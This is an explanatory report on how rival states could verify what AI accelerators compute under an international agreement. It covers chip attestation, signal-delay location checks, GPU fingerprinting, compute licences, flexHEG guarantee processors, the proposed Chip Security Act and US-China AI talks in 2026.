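# Hardware Verification of AI Chips Between Parties That Do Not Trust Each Other

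## What there is to verify, and who distrusts whose chips

Hardware verification of AI chips means checking claims about AI development by examining the machines that do the computing. Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count these chips, seal them and attach monitors to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, points out that other ingredients of AI are harder to track, because electrical power has too many other uses to indicate AI development and code and data take up hardly any space. The paper therefore proposes accounting for the chips.

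Suppose two rival states agree that neither will widely deploy a new AI model until it has passed a set of safety tests. One of them runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. It has to convince the other that those chips trained the models it reported and ran only the ones that passed. It also wants to keep the models, their code and its customers' messages secret, and its rival would profit from stealing any of them. Baker and colleagues call the state that must prove its case the Prover and the state or international body that checks the Verifier, terms they take from computer security.

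### Accelerators, clusters and two networks

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are examples. Operators typically put several accelerators, often eight, in one server and connect many servers into a cluster.

A cluster usually has two networks. The backend network links the accelerators to one another, often at hundreds of gigabits per second per chip, because many chips work on one model together and constantly exchange intermediate results. The frontend network links the cluster to storage, the operator's staff and the outside world, and carries far less data.

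The model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for them. Each accelerator computes corrections from its share of the data, the accelerators pool their corrections over the backend, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model. A customer's question comes in over the frontend, and the accelerators use the weights to compute and send back an answer of perhaps a few kilobytes.

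A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a thief who succeeds once can take the result of months of work.

### Committing to a record without showing it

Much of what follows depends on a cryptographic tool called a hash commitment. A hash function turns any data, whether a word or a terabyte, into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 string, or to recover a hard-to-guess input from its string.

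Say the Prover's cluster answers a customer on Monday. The Prover records the question, the answer and the name of the model, adds a long random number so that nobody can work out the record by guessing, and gives the Verifier only a hash of the record. On Friday the Verifier picks that hash and demands the record. The Prover has to produce exactly Monday's data, since changing one letter would change the hash.

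A commitment stops the Prover from changing a record later, but the record could have been false from the start, so something else has to tie it to what the chips did. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes doing this with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The Verifier receives signed hashes of the traffic, and the Prover keeps the readable data. The Verifier later requests a random sample, which is examined in a closed environment on the Prover's site, and only a finding in a format both sides agreed on beforehand leaves that environment.

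### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues limit the task to large-scale computing, meaning the amount that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. To police anything smaller, inspectors would have to check minor clusters and even consumer hardware, using more precise methods. The threshold could also be higher, because they note that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

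Within that limit, owners first declare which clusters they have and what they use them for. The Verifier then has four things to establish, which Baker and colleagues call subgoals:

- 1A: the declared work is described correctly. A Prover might file the records of a harmless training run when the chips actually did a different one.
- 1B: the work, correctly described, complies with the rules. A Prover might honestly declare training data that include forbidden biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.
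- 2A: no undeclared large-scale work runs on declared chips. A Prover might report a cluster as half idle and use the idle half in secret.
- 2B: no large-scale clusters exist that the owner has not declared, whether in one hidden building or scattered over many sites.

Meeting all four subgoals would rule out a large-scale violation. But a cheat needs to beat only one of them and will choose the easiest, so the regime is about as good as its weakest check. If the chance of detection is 95 percent on three subgoals and 20 percent on the fourth, the Verifier should assume a 20 percent chance of catching a violation. A cheat could also spread one violation over several subgoals and keep each part below the threshold, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall threshold to leave a margin.

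Hardware monitors help most with subgoals 1A and 2A because they sit on or beside chips that the Verifier already knows about. Detecting hidden clusters requires other means, such as inspections to confirm that chips have not left their declared site. The six layers of verification in the RAND paper include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Subgoal 1B depends on having a rule worth checking, which no device can supply. A limit on the number of operations in a training run is easy to write down but may miss the dangerous models.

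Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations used on a model or the split between training and inference, are too coarse as evidence. In the hardest violation he considers, a Prover runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign, which need not change any of the totals. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (a single run of an input through a model), though he asks readers whether this is too ambitious. Baker and colleagues' scope would leave out small operations of this kind, which is a real gap because, as they concede, dangerous use of a frontier model may not need scale. Closing that gap would require a record full of the customer data that the Prover most wants to protect.

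### Fear on both sides

The Verifier fears that the Prover is hiding work, and the Prover fears that the Verifier's equipment is there to steal. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that each state acts as one with all of its domestic companies and has the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. The Prover's cloud company, chip designer and maintenance crew may then all be helping to cheat, and the engineers who supply the Verifier's monitors may be working for its intelligence service.

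Baker and colleagues think sharing a list of data centres and their chips would be tolerable, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Model weights and training code are more sensitive because anyone who obtains them can use them directly.

Neither kind of cheating is easy in a monitored building. A Prover that merely unplugs a tap leaves a gap in the stream of hashes, so it would have to make the Verifier's device produce a false but plausible record instead. A Verifier trying to steal data would have to get it out through the tap's own fibre-optic cable, a side channel such as radio or sound, or a corrupted inspector. Still, a monitor that takes in enough data to expose a cheating Prover also takes in enough to make theft worthwhile.

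The manufacturer is the obvious choice to verify what chips did because it already has a similar role. Baker and colleagues explain that the vendor normally decides which low-level software a chip with secure start-up will accept. A vendor or a cloud company could vouch for the chips' activity if both states believed it, but these companies answer to governments. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own after officials assessed its capabilities (Fortune, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

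These were public orders to withhold products and services. They don't show that any government has made a vendor falsify a chip's reports or build in a way to extract data. A rival still has to allow for such an order, because it would probably never hear of one. Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, and even less likely to trust them to resist the vendors' own governments. His working rule is that a state should not trust any digital chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection. Baker and colleagues also list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems, but they are more hopeful that inspectors could detect hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip.

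Neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust data about the other's clusters when it comes from chips the other designed. The problem is worse when one side owns chips that the other designed, because both sides may then distrust the data. Nvidia's H200, for example, was in November the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under an American licence. In a Chinese data centre full of H200s, the Chinese side may suspect the designer, and the American side may suspect the owner, who has had physical possession of the chips.

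### Cheating that must stay hidden

All this might suggest that verification needs perfect security against the two most capable attackers on earth. Cankaya rejects that conclusion with the help of a model from cryptography, which Aumann and Lindell set out in "Security Against Covert Adversaries". A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

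*p* × *C* > *G*.

If exposure would cost a state ten times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 10 percent is enough.

Random sampling can achieve such odds with few audits. Suppose the Verifier audits one job in every thousand and an audit always recognises a forbidden job. The chance of catching at least one of *n* forbidden jobs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 100 jobs and 95 percent for 3,000. A covert attacker loses the first time it is detected, so it can't keep trying after a failure as an open attacker can. The same risk restrains the Verifier, whose smuggling device also has to escape notice every time. System designers can therefore combine imperfect checks until cheating looks too risky, without having to make every attack impossible.

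Cankaya names two serious limits of the model. First, states can secretly test attacks on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work reliably. Second, a failed hash may result from fraud, a software fault, or a stray particle that flipped one bit in memory, and the mismatch alone does not show which. He expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false mismatch per million would raise an alarm daily. Ignoring the alarms could let a cheat go unnoticed, but treating each one as a breach would make the agreement collapse. Cankaya proposes a procedure, fixed in advance, for disclosing more information step by step until both sides can attribute the mismatch to error or malice, but he has not yet worked it out.

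Another weakness of the inequality is that a state expecting a decisive military lead from one secret training run may set *G* so high that no realistic penalty outweighs it. Detection is then useful only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond.

### The political occasion in 2026

Until recently, this problem concerned only a handful of specialists. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international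 coordination", and another, Dean Ball, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

The two governments have since begun to talk. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, match on both points. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

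In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After another meeting in Shenzhen, he announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

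As of late November 2026, none of the announced terms requires either state to show the other what its chips computed, and such a requirement does not look close. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for reporting incidents but no comprehensive governance of AI, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The engineers are designing for a treaty that nobody has drafted, and they disagree about what to trust.

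The two states have three options. They can rely on the security features that vendors already build into commercial accelerators. They can build new hardware, attached to the accelerators, that both states can inspect well enough to trust. Or they can leave the accelerators untrusted and monitor the links that carry data in and out of them.

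## Relying on security features built into commercial chips

The cheapest approach is to start with the security features that manufacturers already build into chips. A recent Nvidia data-centre GPU leaves the factory with its own secret key, start-up checks that block unapproved firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), and circuits that encrypt data. These features let a bank, for example, rent a GPU without having to trust the cloud company that owns it. If a government could also use them to check where a chip is and how much it has computed, nobody would have to design a new chip and wait years for factories to produce it.

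Aarne, Fist and Withers made this case in 2024 in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The same year, Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a "fixed set", which limits how many chips can work together, and licences that limit how long a chip can run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) brought these ideas together in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They point out that some mechanisms may need only a software update. A redesigned chip, by contrast, could take several years to reach production, and manufacturers are shipping ever more chips without any such mechanism.

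Built-in features also suit rules that one state sets for the chips it sells. The United States can make a location check a condition of export, and a foreign buyer must then accept the condition or go without the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that could be running within about a year. They consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still get round it.

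Inspection by eye can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real machines had already left. A dummy server can't produce a signature that requires the secret key inside a real chip.

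### Attestation and trusted execution environments

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. For a GPU it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the vendor puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. A checker sends the chip a new random number.
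4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The checker uses the vendor's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The random number shows that the answer is new, and the hashes show whether the firmware is an approved version.

A trusted execution environment isolates running code and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, including the administrator. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 has circuits for encrypting traffic between one GPU and its host computer. Protecting a job spread over many GPUs would probably require encrypting the links between them too.

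These features let a checker see which software a chip started with. For arms control, the Verifier also needs to know what work the chip did, so O’Gara and colleagues propose that chips sign measurements of their activity. The simplest version, compute accounting, counts clock cycles or operations. A more ambitious version would sort jobs into types, since frontier training has recognisable signs such as steady peak use and regular patterns of communication. The most detailed version would run a test inside the protected environment, for instance to check whether a training set contains forbidden material, and reveal only the result.

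An owner could cheat by tampering with the meters, adding pointless calculations to disguise the job, or withholding some of the chips' reports. Suppose a rule requires owners to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a former US executive order. A training run on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days, uses about 3 × 10²⁶. If the owner hands over reports from only 30,000 of the chips, the total is about 9 × 10²⁵ and the run appears to fall below the threshold, even though every signature is genuine. The Verifier therefore also has to know which chips were working together.

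### Fixed sets and offline licences

RAND's fixed set would settle that question when the servers are assembled. The builder joins a certain number of chips into a pod, with fast links inside the pod and only slow ones to the outside. Each chip exchanges data only with others in its pod. A root of trust (the component on which the other security claims depend) disables the chips if it detects unauthorised changes.

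The slow outside link makes it hard to combine pods into one big training cluster. Suppose the chips must exchange a terabyte of corrections at every training step. The exchange takes one second inside a pod, at a terabyte per second, and about 17 minutes between pods, at a gigabyte per second. At the slower speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take more than three years. The link could still carry an enormous number of customers' short questions and answers.

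A less strict variant limits how many other chips each chip can connect to, and a regulator can adjust the limit. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and stops adding connections when it reaches the limit. The regulator could enforce this by encrypting all traffic between chips and controlling who gets the keys.

O'Gara and colleagues list several ways around both designs. A few compromised devices could pass averaged corrections between pods, so a cheater would not have to compromise every chip. Developers are also learning to train models over slow links. And chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements without also admitting extra chips.

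Offline licensing limits how much work a chip can do, not how many connections it has. A licence is a small signed file that lets a chip do a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner can't alter, and a meter then counts down the allowance. When it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. Petrie, who worked out a detailed version in 2024, favours clock cycles as the unit because they are easy to count and roughly track the number of operations. At two billion cycles per second, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under six days.

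The file contains simple protections against fraud. The licensor's signature prevents owners from writing their own licences. A serial number that rises with each licence prevents an owner from reusing an old one, and a device number ties the licence to one chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as at an early stage.

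The weak points are the meter, the mechanism that stops the chip, and the firmware. An owner who can reinstall firmware from before the licensing rules can bypass the licence. Some chips, apparently including the H100, have protection against such a rollback, but Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the current protection is probably not secure enough and suggests that new chips may be necessary. This weakens the claim that an update could bring existing chips under control.

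### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location is the claim that existing chips can support most easily. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

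If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. Light in a vacuum covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 500 kilometres. The limit for each landmark defines a circle around it on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

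A chip's owner can easily delay a reply, but that only enlarges the circle of possible locations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip as being in a forbidden country if the measurements can't rule it out. Making a reply arrive too early is much harder. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so even at the speed of light, a signal would take about 17 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back.

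Speeding up the reply does help a cheat if the landmark estimates distance from normal internet delays, which include detours and queues. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use private fibre to reply faster than those estimates assume and make a chip seem to be somewhere else. A Verifier can avoid this by relying only on the physical limit, though this makes the circles larger. Against a state, which might have radio or satellite links, the Verifier should also use the 750 kilometres in the example instead of the 500.

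Location checks are cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. A rudimentary prototype has worked on H100 chips. However, the checks miss chips in warehouses or shipping crates, which can't respond. One supplement would be to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to, for instance, the nearest American embassy.

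The more serious problem is that the landmark measures the distance to whatever device signed the reply. An owner who obtains a chip's key can put the key in a decoy in Singapore and move the chip to Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its protected environment to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Attackers with such access have extracted keys from commercial secure hardware.

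### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel instead recognise a chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in it. In their test, the many small processors inside a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and a record of many races serves as a fingerprint. The checker sends a different random number, or seed, each time, which changes the course of the races, so an owner can't store one answer and send it again after moving the chip.

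They tested this with 480 runs on 24 rented H200s, ten for each combination of chip and seed, with two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs to register a chip and the other two to test it, and matched 98.8 percent of single runs to the right GPU. When they took the better match of two runs, every match was correct, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent. They did not test whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or large changes in temperature, and a real system would have to distinguish millions of chips.

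Fingerprinting also conflicts with timing. One run of the fingerprinting test takes about 2.9 seconds, while the distance check in the example above depends on 5 milliseconds, less than 0.2 percent of that. An owner who ran the test 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip 2,900 kilometres away if the signal travels through fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the test or simulate the chip in time, and they have not yet ruled out either.

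Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, considered a customer who rents a GPU and has no access to the vendor's attestation. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's small processors takes to fetch data from different parts of the memory. On one GPU under full load, these delays hardly changed over six hours. They also distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but the two were different products with different numbers of processors. The evidence that fingerprints can tell apart chips of the same model comes from Tee and Happel and from older work.

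Alpay and Alpay located a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's newer GPUs, without needing a key from Nvidia. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring probes. Of the 169 probes that got a response, they discarded one because it reported a physically impossible time. The other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

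Precision depended on having a probe nearby. The closest one received its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which means a distance of at most 79 kilometres at the speed of light in fibre, or 118 kilometres at the full speed of light. For an older V100 GPU, whose nearest usable landmark was farther away, 167 probes gave a result within 270 kilometres. An earlier attempt with 30 landmarks was too coarse to rule out Reykjavik as the location of a server in Sofia.

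Those servers were not trying to hide. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint would expose an owner who forwards the challenges to another machine, since the other machine has a different map. In their test, though, the probes timed a network port on the server, while the GPU program ran separately and took seconds. Hashing both results into one certificate prevents later changes, but it doesn't prove that the GPU was attached to the server that answered the probes. An owner could cheat by keeping a small server in the approved city and running the GPU program elsewhere. Closing this gap would require a fingerprint test that finishes within the time limit of the distance check.

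### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have meanwhile moved ahead with the version that depends on the vendor. Senator Tom Cotton's original *Chip Security Act* (US Senate, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including ways to check what chips are computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work.

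In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a less strict version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Signal-delay checks would qualify, as would regular on-site audits or statements from a reliable company that controls the chips and can account for all of them. The rules could differ by region and buyer, and would not apply to chips inside the United States.

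The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act was then likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done with every annual defence bill for half a century.

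There has been disagreement about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview.

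Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says more than 100,000 GPUs are already covered, but it has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

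The tool is a program on the customer's servers that collects readings and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it works with three generations of chips and adds cryptographic attestation on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest of the three. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The number of chips covered therefore shows that Nvidia can run such a system at scale, but not how well the system would resist an owner who wants to deceive it.

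### Backdoors and kill switches

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the alleged risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and American experts who considered tracking and remote shutdown (a "kill switch") mature technologies. Its public notice gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

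Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because criminals and hostile states could learn to use a control that a government had ordered. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to install. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* predicts that location checks would also introduce weaknesses into the systems that run on the chips.

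The worry is weaker for location than for licensing. To answer a landmark, a chip only has to sign a random number, and the landmark needs no control over the chip. Adding code to a chip still creates some risk, and a mistake in code that runs on every exported GPU would be serious. But a licensed chip stops working unless the licensor renews its permission. For the owner, this is a kill switch, whatever its purpose, and an attack on the licensor or a dispute with it could shut down a data centre.

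Supporters of the Chip Security Act can also point to a clause in Huizenga's text saying that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside permitted areas, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A Chinese official would notice that the clause doesn't forbid such measures. Another part of the text allows the department to require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study, and the official would remember what the 2025 bill proposed to study.

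Even a clear ban would not resolve China's concern, because a company that signs a chip's firmware can change what the chip does through an update. Nvidia's denials about its chips may be true, but a rival government can't verify them.

### Whose key

The CNAS report distinguishes three settings by how hard the chips' owner will try to cheat. In the mildest, the owner spends little and is anxious to avoid discovery. In the next, the owner spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden. In the most hostile, the owner spends heavily and doesn't care about being discovered. An exporter mostly faces the first two. A smuggler with 5,000 chips would have to extract thousands of keys without ruining the chips, and keep a convincing decoy running for each chip. The check succeeds if this makes smuggling unprofitable, even if a few chips get through.

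The exporter also has good reason to trust the vendor's certificates. Nvidia is subject to American law, so the American government can inspect its records, question its staff and fine it for false reports. Nvidia could still make mistakes or deliberately overlook problems with a profitable sale.

Suppose the United States has to convince China that a cluster in Texas ran only declared work. Every signature from the cluster traces back to a certificate from Nvidia. If the US government secretly ordered Nvidia to certify an additional key, officials could put that key in an ordinary server and use it to sign reports for a GPU that doesn't exist. The signatures would be valid, and nobody would have to break into a chip. The United States would have the same reason to doubt reports signed with a Chinese company's key.

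The United States could rely on certificates from American chips in a Chinese data centre only while the chips' keys stayed secret. The Chinese state has laboratories and plenty of time to extract those keys, and it would gain far more than a smuggler from doing so, because it could hide a training run that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Some changes would spread the trust more evenly. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of several parties issuing licences together, so that no government could grant or refuse permission alone. Rival states could also record the fingerprints of each other's chips and identify them without the vendor's key. Neither change would show that the meter inside the chip counts correctly, or that the firmware accurately reports what the chip computed. To establish both, the states would need either a component that each had inspected, such as the jointly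 auditable processor in the flexHEG proposal, or evidence that they collect outside the chip.

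## Building hardware that both sides can trust

A state that distrusts a vendor's meter might accept one that its own engineers and the other state's engineers had inspected together, down to the circuits and code. Neither state would then have to trust the other, or a company that answers to the other.

A jointly inspected device beside the accelerator also has practical advantages over an auditor who arrives later. Training data and model weights pass through it in readable form, so it can check them on the spot and release only a conclusion, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations". It can also stop a training run at the limit, whereas an auditor who examines last month's records may discover that the owner has already trained a forbidden model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that the device could encrypt a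 finished model so that only approved devices can run it. This would prevent a thief from using a stolen copy and the owner from running the model elsewhere without its safeguards.

People often confuse two proposals for hardware that both states can trust. One would replace today's accelerators with a new one whose design, design software and supply chain are all open to both states. The other, the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), keeps ordinary accelerators and attaches a small processor that both states can inspect.

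### An accelerator with an open design and supply chain

Many companies take part in making a chip. Engineers describe its logic in something like a programming language, design software turns the description into a layout of transistors, and a factory prints the layout on silicon. Other factories make the memory and join the parts in one package. Anyone who controls one stage can add something that the files from earlier stages don't show. To trust the whole accelerator, both states would have to inspect:

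- the files that describe the logic, and the firmware
- the design software, because a doctored version could add circuits that appear nowhere in those files
- the masks and machines with which the factory prints the chip
- the memory and the packaging
- a sample of finished chips, to compare them with the layout.

Almost everything on this list is harder for fast chips. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, and its smallest features are far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Only a few factories can make such chips. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and they don't publish their designs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. A state that strictly followed Cankaya's rule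 of trusting only digital chips made and assembled at home therefore couldn't trust any frontier accelerator.

The two states could agree to use simpler chips made with an older production process, which would be easier to inspect but slower. If these chips ran at a tenth of the speed of ordinary ones, a data centre would need a million of them to replace 100,000 ordinary chips, along with far more electricity and cabling. Each state would then have a strong reason to keep some ordinary chips running in secret.

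A slow trusted accelerator could still be useful for small jobs. Petrie and colleagues point out that even prototype quantities of hardware that both sides trust would allow joint tests of finished models. Running such a test in a day instead of an hour would do little harm, but slow hardware would be a serious problem for training if it stretched a three-month run to three years.

### A small processor beside an ordinary chip

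FlexHEG avoids the speed problem by reducing the amount of hardware both sides must trust. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, came up with the concept. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set two conditions for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

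The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, checks whether it follows the rules, and signs statements about what it found. A secure enclosure around the processor and the accelerator protects them from physical tampering. The guarantee processor can be simple because it doesn't have to do the accelerator's work, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing an accelerator company's secrets.

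The guarantee processor needs some computing power of its own. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 small processors in a Blackwell GPU, or about half a percent of the GPU's computing power. The accelerator can't predict which results the guarantee processor will recompute. If each result has a 1-in-192 chance of being checked, an accelerator that falsifies 600 results will be caught about 96 percent of the time. The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, protected storage for its keys and a way to reject unauthorised updates.

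Designers could start from an open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, or Caliptra, a block that companies can build into data-centre chips. Both check firmware at start-up and protect keys, as a guarantee processor must. Designers would still have to add the parts that read the accelerator's data and check compliance with the rules.

Publishing a design doesn't prove that it is harmless. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers in which the National Security Agency is suspected of planting a weakness. They therefore want engineers from both sides to justify every design choice to each other and, if that isn't enough, to design the device together from scratch. They expect this to matter most for the tamper-proof enclosure, because engineers can check a processor's logic with mathematical proofs but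 have no comparable method for checking an enclosure.

The factory could also build something other than the published design. Inspectors could compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the design, though experts disagree about how much this can prove. Another remedy is to use an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure is easier to inspect, and engineers can arrange the same logic differently on each chip, so a saboteur in the factory can't predict which circuits to attack.

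The two states could also each supply a guarantee processor and require the outputs to match. Neither would then have to trust the other's chip, but either could stop the accelerator by making its own chip disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. Between two rivals, however, whoever supplied the third processor would decide the result whenever the other two disagreed.

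### What to measure and where to attach it

A guarantee processor could use several kinds of data. The contents of the accelerator's memory are the most revealing because they include the model. The instructions sent to the accelerator show what work it was given, network traffic shows which accelerators worked together, and counters inside the chip record operations. Power use reveals less about the job, but an owner can't easily fake it without changing the hardware. If the processor combines these sources, a cheating owner has to fake several kinds of data that agree with each other.

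How much of this the processor can read, and how far anyone can trust the readings, depends on where it is. Petrie and Aarne compare four routes:

| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the host computer logs the code and data, and a trusted execution environment signs the log | Works on some existing machines | The owner can run other software instead, so it can report but not enforce |
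| Firmware | The vendor reprograms a processor that is already in the accelerator or attached to it | Can read the chip's state directly and refuse unlicensed work | Usually needs the vendor's signature and runs on a closed chip |
| Retrofitted hardware | A new component joins or replaces an existing one | Other companies can build it, and both states can inspect it | Easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator |
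| Integrated hardware | The guarantee processor becomes part of the accelerator's chip or circuit board | Hardest to remove or deceive | Needs a redesign of each accelerator and leaves out existing ones |

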